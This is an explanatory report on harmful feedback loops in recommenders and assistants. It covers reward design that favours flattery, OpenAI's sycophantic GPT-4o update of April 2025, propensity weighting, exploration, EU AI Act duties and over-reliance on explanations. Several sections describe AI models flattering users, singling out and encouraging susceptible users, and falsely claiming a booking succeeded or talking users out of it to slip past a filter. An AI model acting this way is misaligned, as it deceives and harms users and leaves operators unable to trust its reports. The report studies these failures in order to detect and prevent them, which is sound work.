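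The face experiment does not test the full loop, since the researchers did not train another model on the answers of people the first model had biased. They also don't know how long the drift lasts. People judging a face after half a second have little besides the model's answer to rely on, and a programmer who can run the code may be harder to influence. Still, the result points to a possible weakness in a common safeguard. Adam and colleagues suggest recording a clinician's opinion before showing the model's prediction, so that the operator can measure the model's influence. This prevents the clinician from copying that prediction, but the clinician's opinion may already reflect months of earlier predictions.

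### When approval outweighs quality

Users may also give high ratings to answers that serve them poorly. A model trained on these ratings can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. This is a form of reward hacking, like the needless questions that Composer learned to ask.

Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. An honest answer sets out the risks and scores 1.0 on quality and 0.4 on approval. An agreeable answer praises the plan, plays down the risks, and scores 0.7 on quality and 0.6 on approval. If approval has weight w in the reward signal and quality has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's reward is 1 − 0.6w and the agreeable answer's is 0.7 − 0.1w. The honest answer scores higher until w reaches 0.6. It leads by 0.70 to 0.65 when w is 0.5, but when w is 0.7 the agreeable answer leads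 by 0.63 to 0.58, and training will reinforce the agreeable answer.

The agreeable answer can also win without any change in the weights. If the quality judge misses half of that answer's faults and scores it 0.85, it wins whenever approval has more than about 43% of the weight. Adding another signal that tends to rise with approval, such as return visits, may have a similar effect because it leaves less weight for quality.

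A small difference in reward can produce a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses training on a reward learned from people's preferences. In the simplest version of its model, all agreeable answers earn one reward and all honest answers earn another. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(βd), where d is the agreeable answer's reward minus the honest answer's, and β is how strongly training optimises for reward.

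In the restaurant example, with 70% of the weight on approval, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by 0.05. If the model starts by agreeing with a mistaken user 20% of the time, training raises that to 40% when β is 20 and 65% when β is 40. If the model never agrees with a particular mistake, training has no agreement to amplify, so the risk is greater where the model is unsure. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, such differences in reward were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration tested.

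### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

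Offline tests before the release, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release checks measured it. The company gave the users' positive response more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

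OpenAI's A/B test was a weaker check than it may have seemed. The company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests also measure such ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. Flattery that won users' approval could therefore have helped the model in both training and testing.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

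OpenAI had direct knowledge of what it changed, what its tests showed, what its testers said and why it went ahead. Its explanation of the cause, which it calls an "early assessment", is less certain. According to that assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In neither statement did OpenAI report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct test of that signal's contribution.

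OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block future releases even when A/B results were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it said it would announce even subtle changes from then on. Without an announcement, a user who suddenly received more praise could not easily tell whether their work or the model had changed.

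### What later evidence adds

The closest controlled evidence is Meta's test with hearts, which Han and colleagues published in May 2025. Helpfulness scores fell as Meta gave hearts more weight. This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, although the test involved a different company, model and signal.

However, users do not simply prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between answers, using a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28% of comparisons, less agreeable in 20% and equally agreeable in the rest. In Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 15.8% of comparisons and less agreeable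 in 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for instance when the user had made a valid factual claim.

Invalid claims about moral or personal matters were an exception to these averages. When the user had made one, the gap in favour of agreement was 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment showed a 2-point gap against agreement. Training on public votes could therefore particularly harm advice about quarrels and relationships, even if the votes look sound overall. The study did not examine thumbs ratings, which people give to a single answer without seeing an alternative.

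Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found sources of sycophancy other than human ratings. They trained a small model on scores from an automated judge, and it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they downplayed them. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. An assistant may therefore still be sycophantic after its operator stops training it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

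This also bears on one of OpenAI's promised remedies, more personalisation. The company's examples were mostly controls that users set themselves, such as a choice of personalities, and these may not have the same effect as a profile the system infers. But a system that adapts its tone to a user's preferences still has to avoid changing its factual claims to suit them.

The problem extends beyond one company's models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which 11 models, in 48% of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

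Flattery can also strengthen the loop by increasing users' trust in the model. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, which found that sycophantic answers made users trust, prefer and depend on the model more. The same answers could make people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts. If these users also give higher ratings, training will reinforce advice that leaves them worse off.

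### Models that treat susceptible users differently

Sycophancy is harder to notice if a model directs it at only a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, users talked about harmful things they wanted to do. Most gave better ratings to sound advice, but a small group gave better ratings to encouragement. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise its members from what they revealed about themselves. It encouraged them and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

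A calculation with invented numbers shows why training on user approval leads a model to encourage only susceptible users. Suppose 80% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible users approve of sound advice, while 20% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible users approve of encouragement. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone sound advice earns 79.0% approval overall. Giving the susceptible users encouragement instead raises that to 80.2%. An operator who looks only at the average will see a small improvement.

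Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users. Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data.

Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but it had a side effect in a setting where the assistant tried to book tickets and the booking tool failed. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when there was no filter, but with the filter it learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

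Williams and colleagues used language models as the users instead of real people and decided in advance that some of them would reward harmful advice. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. The experiments show what training can produce if such users exist, but not how often this happens in deployed systems. The researchers reply that a small minority of such users would be enough, which seems plausible for services with hundreds of millions of users.

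Follow-up work has only partly addressed whether deployed models learn to single out susceptible people. Han and colleagues trained on feedback from real users, but they reported average results, which would not reveal whether a model treated a small group differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that information about a user can increase inappropriate agreement, but the models they tested had not learned from those users' ratings.

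### Faults that users find

Despite these risks, operators need user feedback because it reveals faults that offline tests miss. OpenAI's offline tests did not detect GPT-4o's sycophancy, but the company recognised it within days by monitoring real use, including users' feedback. OpenAI also says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A main lesson for the company was that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Han and colleagues add that expert annotators follow written guidelines and may not share everyday users' priorities.

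The case for collecting and investigating feedback is stronger than the case for using approval as a reward. Someone who investigates a complaint can find out whether the answer was wrong or merely unwelcome, but a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings treats both cases the same. An operator can therefore respond quickly to complaints but should be slower to train on praise, especially for personal advice.

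User feedback also can't reveal errors that nobody notices. In the insurance example, the staff would never complain about the 50 wrong categories they accepted. To find them, the company would need people to reclassify a random sample of claims without seeing the assistant's suggestions, preferably people who haven't spent months working with the assistant.

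## Detecting a harmful loop and correcting it

A blind check of a random sample finds errors that no user reports, but it won't show whether users' attention is narrowing or whether a model has begun to flatter people. An operator therefore needs several kinds of measurement. The first two steps below have to be in place before anything goes wrong, because nobody can determine afterwards what users would have done with recommendations they never saw.

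| Step | Failure it reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log every item shown, with its position, the model version and the probability of showing it | Items that look unpopular only because few people saw them | Storage, and more personal data to protect |
| 2. Keep small groups of users on random or frozen recommendations | Slow changes that affect all other users at once | Worse recommendations for those groups |
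| 3. Track concentration, diversity and independently checked accuracy across updates | Rising engagement that hides narrower or less accurate recommendations | Expert time |
| 4. Test each update for behaviour that users may wrongly reward | Flattery, false claims of success, avoidance of hard tasks | Writing new tests, and delayed releases |
| 5. Release in stages, with an earlier version ready to restore | Faults that the tests missed | Slower releases, and several versions to maintain |

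### Correcting for who rated and what they saw

An operator can use the logged probabilities, called propensities, to correct a biased average. Inverse propensity weighting divides each rating by the probability of observing it. Statisticians had long used this method for surveys and medical studies when Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues applied it to recommenders in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016).

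Suppose 100 fans of an item would each give it 5 stars and 100 other users would each give it 2, so the true average is 3.5. If 80% of the fans and 10% of the others rate it, the log holds 80 fives and 10 twos, which average 4.67. Dividing each rating by its propensity, the probability that the user rates the item, turns the fans' total into 500 (80 × 5 / 0.8) and the others' into 200 (10 × 2 / 0.1). The sum, 700, divided by the 200 users gives the true average of 3.5.

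This works because someone with a 10% chance of rating appears in the log one time in ten and then counts ten times. The tenfold weight also makes the estimate noisy. The number of non-fans who rate could easily be 7 or 13 instead of 10, which would change the estimate to 3.2 or 3.8. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users, which would give 3.8 for 7 raters and 3.3 for 13. This variant is slightly biased, but its estimates often vary less.

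Wrong propensities bias the result, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias. If the operator believes 20% of the non-fans rate the item when only 10% do, the basic method gives 3.0. If the operator believes 5% do, it gives 4.5. Schnabel and colleagues point out that overestimating small propensities may still be worthwhile if it removes more noise than it adds bias.

Reweighting feedback can't recover the views of people who never rate, or reactions to items the system never shows. If a ranker always shows its highest-scoring items, those items have a propensity (the probability of being shown) of 1 and all others 0. Its log can't be used for reweighting unless the operator adds some randomness to what it shows, as Thompson sampling does.

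Ignoring propensities can lead an operator to choose the worse model. Schnabel and colleagues filled in the missing ratings in a public film dataset, then revealed 5% of all the ratings, with high ratings more likely to appear. One flawed predictor mistook some 1-star films for 5-star films, and another mistook the same number of 4-star films for 5-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Estimates from the revealed ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictor look better. Estimates weighted using the propensities matched the true errors.

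They also trained recommenders with and without the weights. Weighting cut the mean squared error for randomly chosen songs from 1.891 to 0.989 on the Yahoo radio ratings that Marlin and colleagues had collected. It cut the error only from 1.202 to 1.093 on ratings of coats by 290 online workers. The researchers had used a few randomly collected ratings to help estimate the propensities for songs, but had only shopper and product characteristics for coats. The datasets differ in other ways, but an operator who can collect even a small random sample probably should.

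Weighting corrects for who responded and what they saw, but not for errors in the responses themselves. If staff accepted a wrong insurance category, their response stays wrong no matter how the operator weights it.

### Keeping some users outside the loop

Random recommendations generate data that depends much less on the model's existing estimates, so the operator can use it to learn whether people would like items that the ranker seldom shows. Measuring a 5% click rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 random showings, and to within a tenth of a point about 180,000.

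*Causal Learning for Socially Responsible AI* (2021) warns that randomising rankings is effective for estimating propensities but can make the service significantly worse to use, because people may not like the items at the top. This is less of a problem if the operator shuffles only the 20 best candidates, but the results then cover only those candidates. In medicine, giving random advice would be indefensible. The nearest substitute is to have staff record their opinions before they see the model's prediction.

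*Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes long-running holdout groups whose members never receive new features. Over months, comparing them with everyone else reveals the combined effect of updates that may each have been too small to notice. Luo and colleagues argue that platforms should judge interventions like the sleep campaign over the long term and across the whole system, because the campaign's effects lasted for weeks.

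A frozen group is useful only if it is outside the loop. If its model trains on other users' data, the contamination that distorts ordinary A/B tests also distorts this comparison. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this "symbiosis bias".

Shared data can also make one of the models worse. Suppose model B uses weather data to show umbrellas only when it rains, while model A has no weather data. If A trains on B's log, it will learn that umbrellas sell well and recommend them in sunshine. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates this kind of mistake in an A/B test, where it persisted as long as both models trained on the combined log. Separate logs solved the problem but left each model with less data.

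The frozen model therefore has to keep its old weights or train only on its own group's data. But a model with last year's weights wasn't trained on this year's songs, so a growing gap may reflect its age more than the quality of the updates. Starting a new frozen group every six months or so would limit this problem and spread the burden over more people.

Social networks complicate this further because some features work only if both people have them. With a 10% holdout, users who have the feature can't use it with about a tenth of their contacts, so they don't experience its full effect.

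### What to track from one update to the next

The operator should calculate the same measures after every update and compare them over months. The Gini coefficient, catalogue coverage and similarity between users are good first measures of concentration and diversity. Barlacchi and colleagues also count both an item's sales and the number of different people who buy it. A thousand coffee sales could come from 50 regular customers or from a thousand people trying it once, and only in the second case are more people buying the same thing.

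Some measures rise even when nothing is wrong. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach tracked the average number of ratings that recommended items had already received. In one simulation, 8,485 users each added one rating per round to a catalogue of 8,462 items, so random recommendations would have raised an item's count by about one per round. The average for the recommended items rose much faster, which indicated a growing popularity bias. An operator who plotted the average without this baseline could confuse ordinary growth with bias.

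Blind checks of accuracy need large samples. If about 10% of recommendations are wrong, 860 cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 cases from before the change and another 3,800 from after it. Few companies could afford to check that many cases for a model they update every five hours. It is more realistic to check a sample every month, with extra cases from areas where mistakes do the most harm, and compare the current model with the previous month's.

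All of these measures need to be broken down by type of user, because an average would have hidden the difference between women and men in Mansoury and colleagues' film simulation.

### Testing and releasing each update

None of OpenAI's release checks measured GPT-4o's sycophancy, so it is worth keeping a written list of bad behaviours that users may reward, and testing every update for each one. For an assistant, the list might include agreeing with mistaken users, giving unearned praise, falsely claiming to have finished work, and asking needless questions that postpone a hard task.

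Operators can run a simple test for sycophancy by asking an assistant each question twice, once neutrally and once after stating a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant gets 450 of 500 neutral questions right, but abandons the right answer on 50 of those 450 when the user states a wrong one, a rate of 11%. If the rate rises to 18% in the next version, the operator should hold the release until someone finds out why.

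Some test conversations should come from simulated users who reveal that they are easily influenced, because standard tests missed the selective encouragement in Williams and colleagues' experiments. The tests also need replacing regularly, because they can leak into the training data and training may have produced a behaviour they don't cover.

A staged release, for instance to 1%, 10% and then 50% of users, limits how many people a missed fault affects, but early results can be misleading. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that a small test group tries the new model in an environment that the old one still dominates. If a new ranker gives unknown video makers a better chance, they have little reason to publish more while only 1% of viewers use it, so the test would underestimate the benefit. It could also underestimate harm, since a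 ranker that favours hits can hardly change an item's total views when so few viewers use it. Early stages are good for catching broken or offensive output, but the operator should measure concentration again at each stage and for months after the full release.

The rollback plan has to cover the logged data as well as the model, and the team should practise it on an ordinary day, when a mistake would do little harm.

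### Exploration

The remedy for a harmful loop depends on its cause. If the system has too little data on most of its catalogue, it needs exploration, deliberately showing items whose appeal is uncertain. Ordinary A/B tests often make exploration look useless or harmful, because the users shown uncertain items may enjoy them less, while any good items they discover also become available to the control group.

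In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by dividing both the users and the videos of a large short-video platform. For example, 5% of users could see only a random 5% of the videos, and another 5% of users could see only a different 5%. For one group, the system reserved some places in the feed for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, the system stopped reserving places for it, and the researchers counted only its success after that.

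Exploration more than doubled the number of videos that gained over 100 positive reactions within a week (up 119.4%). Over three months, the number passing thresholds from 10,000 to 10 million reactions rose by 48% to 54%, so the extra videos included widely popular ones as well as niche items. The gap between the groups with and without exploration also widened over time, which the researchers attribute to video makers in the exploration group producing more successful videos.

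Su and colleagues tested whether a larger choice of videos benefits viewers by making part of the catalogue unavailable to some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further with larger cuts and over time. This is weaker evidence than the video counts. Losing existing videos may matter more than gaining new ones, and the researchers acknowledge that the benefit could level off as the catalogue grows. They also used a model's predictions of survey answers to determine who counted as satisfied.

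A six-week test gives more direct evidence. The researchers changed the ranker to add more randomness to the scores of videos it was less certain about. Positive reactions to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose. The benefits of exploration can therefore outweigh its drawbacks within weeks, at least on a platform where people value new material.

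Choosing the audience carefully can reduce the number of unsatisfying recommendations made during exploration. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for new items in a short-video service at Google. The filter estimates the share of viewers who are satisfied with an item, then withholds the item from anyone whose predicted chance of satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below that estimate. If 40 of the first 100 viewers were satisfied, and the system started with a uniform prior, the cut-off would be about 31%. If 4 of the first 10 were satisfied, the cut-off would be about 14%, because the estimate would be much less certain.

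In a live test, the filter cut the number of exploratory showings by 20%. The number of items the main system could recommend still grew by 10%, and users were more satisfied with the new items they saw. The paper gives no margins of error, but the result suggests that much exploration is wasted on people unlikely to enjoy the item.

People also differ in how much unfamiliar material they tolerate. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines a saturation point for each user, beyond which more exploration brings no benefit and may reduce engagement or relevance. Showing everyone the same share of exploratory items could therefore bore some users and frustrate others.

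Exploration makes a system's estimates of people's tastes more accurate, but it doesn't improve how the system uses those estimates. If Luo and colleagues are right that the sleep campaign acted as "forced exploration", the campaign gave the platform accurate information about its users, which the platform then used to keep them awake.

### Re-ranking for diversity

When the system has enough data on less popular items but still ranks them low, an operator can re-rank its output. This is quick to introduce because it doesn't change the underlying model. However, it may not keep working once the model trains on the choices people make from the re-ranked lists.

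Holzleitner and colleagues simulated 50 rounds of recommendation and retraining, with eight algorithms, a baseline that recommended the most popular items, and four datasets of films, music and other products. They ran every simulation five times. In each round, every user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random and rated it about 4 out of 5.

They tested two methods of re-ranking. xQuAD moves items up the list if they fall outside the small set of hits that accounts for 80% of all interactions. Calibration is designed to match the mix of popular and obscure items to each user's history, so a fan of obscure bands gets mostly obscure bands. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how far either method can depart from the original ranking.

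On MovieLens-1M, a film dataset with about 96 ratings per user, both methods reduced popularity bias for all 50 rounds. But the reduction was notable only at weights of 0.6 or 0.8, which means giving up much of the original ranking. On Epinions, a product-review dataset with about 35 ratings per user spread over three times as many items, the effect was often limited. xQuAD was often better than Calibration at getting less popular items recommended.

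Holzleitner and colleagues re-ranked the lists in every round, so the lasting effect shows that re-ranking keeps working while it continues, not that an operator can stop after a while. Their simulated users also chose at random from the list. Real users might scroll past the unfamiliar items, and the loop would then learn to rank those items even lower. The researchers acknowledge that they simplified how people choose and that the effects may be stronger or weaker in practice.

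The results also depended on the algorithm. Mult-VAE had some of the widest catalogue coverage on both datasets, and combining it with xQuAD gave the most equal treatment of popular and unpopular items. But the same kind of model had concentrated visits in Mauro and colleagues' simulation of New York. An operator should test the combination of algorithm and re-ranking on its own data before relying on either result.

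### Independent labels and a cap on approval

Exploration and re-ranking change which items people see, but they don't help when users accept wrong answers or reward flattery, because extra exposure only collects more of the same misleading feedback. Those problems need labels from a source that the system hasn't influenced, such as a laboratory test, a later audit or a reviewer who hasn't seen the recommendation. These labels are slow and expensive to obtain, so most operators can get them for only a small share of cases.

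Asking users for a more considered judgment takes fewer resources. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* reports a live test of a video recommender trained partly on questionnaire answers. Watch time and reported satisfaction rose, and reported dissatisfaction fell. However, questionnaires were both a source of training data and part of the evidence that the training worked, much as thumbs ratings were for GPT-4o.

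An operator can also cap the weight of user approval in the reward signal. This takes almost no effort, but, as in the restaurant example, the right cap depends on how well the quality judge spots faults. A cap limits the damage from misleading approval but adds no information about which answers are right, so it works best as a temporary measure while the operator collects independent labels.

### What the EU AI Act requires

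European law addresses feedback loops directly, but only in AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Most video feeds and coding assistants fall outside both groups.

Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures. The article doesn't name the measures or set a limit on acceptable bias. It also doesn't specify whether a model that staff retrain twice a year "continues to learn", although the risk is much the same.

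According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to remain aware of automation bias, to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiments underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. A provider could learn more by measuring how many of the system's errors the overseers accept.

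As of December 2026, neither duty applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. It cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. The wording of both articles stays the same, but the Commission can limit how they apply to some Annex I products where other EU laws give equal protection.

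Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It isn't obvious how the exemption applies to a model whose weights change every week while its architecture stays the same.

The same regulation makes it easier to break results down by ethnicity or health, which requires sensitive personal data that EU law generally restricts. It now allows providers and deployers of AI systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. For systems that are not high-risk, it mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs as a particular reason to do so. The operator must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

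## Explaining recommendations so that people rely on them when they are right

Blind checks and exploration can improve a system's recommendations, but people still have to decide whether to follow each one. Many operators attach explanations to help them decide. A convincing explanation can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations as well as right ones, so operators need to measure its effect on both.

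### Measuring reliance

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Users who reject a recommendation choose the opposite answer, so they are right whenever they reject a wrong one. The table compares users' results with no explanation and with each of two explanations.

| | Correct ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Agreement | Final accuracy |
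|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76 | 16 | 5% | 80% | 92% | 80% |
| Explanation A | 79 | 19 | 1.25% | 95% | 98% | 80% |
| Explanation B | 72 | 8 | 10% | 40% | 80% | 84% |

Under-reliance is the share of correct recommendations that users reject, and over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that they accept. Without an explanation, users reject 4 of 80 correct recommendations and accept 16 of 20 wrong ones. With explanation A, they accept three more correct recommendations but also three more wrong ones, so there is no net gain. With explanation B, they reject four more correct recommendations but also eight more wrong ones, a net gain of four correct decisions.

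An operator who judged explanations by how often users agreed with the system would choose A and drop B, even though only B helps. Final accuracy is a better measure, but it doesn't show the risk of using A. If an update cut the system's accuracy to 60% and users kept accepting right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, their final accuracy would be 65% without an explanation, 61% with A and 78% with B.

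B is not always the best choice either. For a system with accuracy a, an explanation that lowers over-reliance by x percentage points and raises under-reliance by y helps only when (1 − a)x is greater than ay. For B, x is 40 and y is 5, so it stops helping once the system is right more than about 89% of the time. An explanation that helps at first can therefore become harmful as the system improves, even if users react to it in the same way.

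Reported trust is a poor substitute for these measures. In Spillner and colleagues' student-dropout experiment, it correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often people agreed with the AI, so differences in trust accounted for only about 6% of the differences in agreement. Agreement also includes cases where people would have given the same answer anyway. Participants overall agreed with 73% of the AI's predictions, but the roughly half who answered before seeing the prediction switched 35% of the time when it contradicted them.

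Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define over-reliance differently. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, count only cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. Other researchers count every wrong recommendation, including those where the person had independently made the same mistake.

Measuring over-reliance also takes a lot of data, because only wrong recommendations count. An estimate accurate to within five percentage points can require 385 wrong recommendations. A system that is wrong 20% of the time makes that many errors in about 1,900 recommendations, but one that is wrong 5% of the time needs 7,700. It is often easier to plant errors in a test with volunteers who know that some of the advice will be wrong.

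### What people can check

Explanations differ most usefully in what they let a person check.

| Explanation | What a user can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "Because you watched" an earlier film | Whether the viewing record is right | Whether the new film is worth watching |
| Highlighted words or features | Whether the system used sensible information | Whether it drew the right conclusion |
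| Confidence score | Over many cases, how often each score is right | What might be wrong in this case |
| Evidence, such as a source passage or a test result | The answer itself | Whether the evidence is complete |
| Counter-argument | Whether a particular objection applies | Which answer is right if it does |
| Stated limitation | Whether the case falls in a known weak area | Whether the system is right this time |

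*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, people have to solve the maze themselves or trust the AI. If the AI draws the route, they can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the AI's answer could still be right, because there might be another route.

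Highlights rarely let a reader check an AI's answer without reading the whole text. If an AI calls a book review positive and highlights a sentence of praise, the reader can confirm that the sentence is positive but still has to read the rest to see whether the review turns negative. A highlighted passage is more useful when it comes from a trusted source and directly answers a factual question.

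To support the argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In the five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 results showed complementary performance, and in those three, people who saw just the recommendation and a confidence score achieved it too.

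The pattern is striking, but the same people proposed the theory and sorted the evidence for it, which is not ideal. At least one classification is disputable. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had listed what appears to be the same trivia study among those without complementary performance, because the AI alone was better than top players.

### Plausible reasons and real causes

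An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its recommendation, regardless of whether the recommendation is right or the explanation sounds reasonable.

A "Because you watched" label may name one small influence among hundreds. The recommended film may be listed mainly because it is popular, brings in revenue, or fills a place reserved for new items. An operator can test the label by removing the earlier film from the viewing history and running the ranker again. If the recommendation doesn't change, that film alone was not the cause, but it may have mattered together with similar films. The operator can check this by removing the whole group from the history.

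Feature explanations usually come from a second calculation. SHAP, a common method, changes the input values and records how the output responds. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues point out in *Unveiling the hidden layer* that such methods approximate a complex model, so their explanations can be incomplete, imprecise or even misleading.

The gap can be wider when a language model writes the explanation, because it can argue fluently for almost any answer. Srinivasan and Thomason had GPT-4o write three or four sentences supporting every possible answer to their questions, right or wrong. They then chose at random whether their simulated assistant would recommend the right answer. Doctors in the study could therefore read a coherent medical argument for a diagnosis picked by chance.

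A later test in the same paper used a real language model, but the explanations still did not fully explain what caused the recommendations. The model generated ten lines of reasoning for each question and recommended the most common answer. The screen showed one line of reasoning that led to that answer. The vote among the ten decided the recommendation, but it appeared only indirectly, as a confidence score.

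Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to whether people make the right decision. This is convincing for the maze, because whether a route is valid doesn't depend on how the AI found it. But faithfulness matters to anyone who wants to predict what the system will do next, or to correct it. If a user removes a film from their history because a label listed it as the reason for unwanted recommendations, and the recommendations stay the same, the user may conclude that the control doesn't work.

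### When explanations raise acceptance and when they help

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people defer to the AI would have raised their accuracy, even an explanation they hadn't read.

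Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Workers on the review tasks could earn an extra bonus only by doing better than the AI.

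On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time with the AI's recommendation and confidence score. When the AI also highlighted the words that led to its recommendation, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores in the other tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, much like explanation A.

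The book reviews were an exception, as highlights were associated with 5% higher accuracy when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so the researchers suggest that participants noticed obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

The experiment also tested counter-arguments. When the AI's confidence was low, it highlighted support for both its top answer and the second most likely one. People then agreed with these low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. A reason to doubt one answer doesn't necessarily help someone find the right one, especially on a logic question with four options.

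Better-written explanations made little difference to accuracy, but people liked them. In the beer task, 70% of participants who saw expert-written explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. An operator who chose explanations by user ratings would have picked the expert ones without improving accuracy.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think about the explanations they were given. Their 199 participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each suggested replacement.

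Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which they had to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace, participants followed it in 64% of decisions with the ordinary explanations and 48% with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing also raised the share of correct choices on these questions from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI got 49% right.

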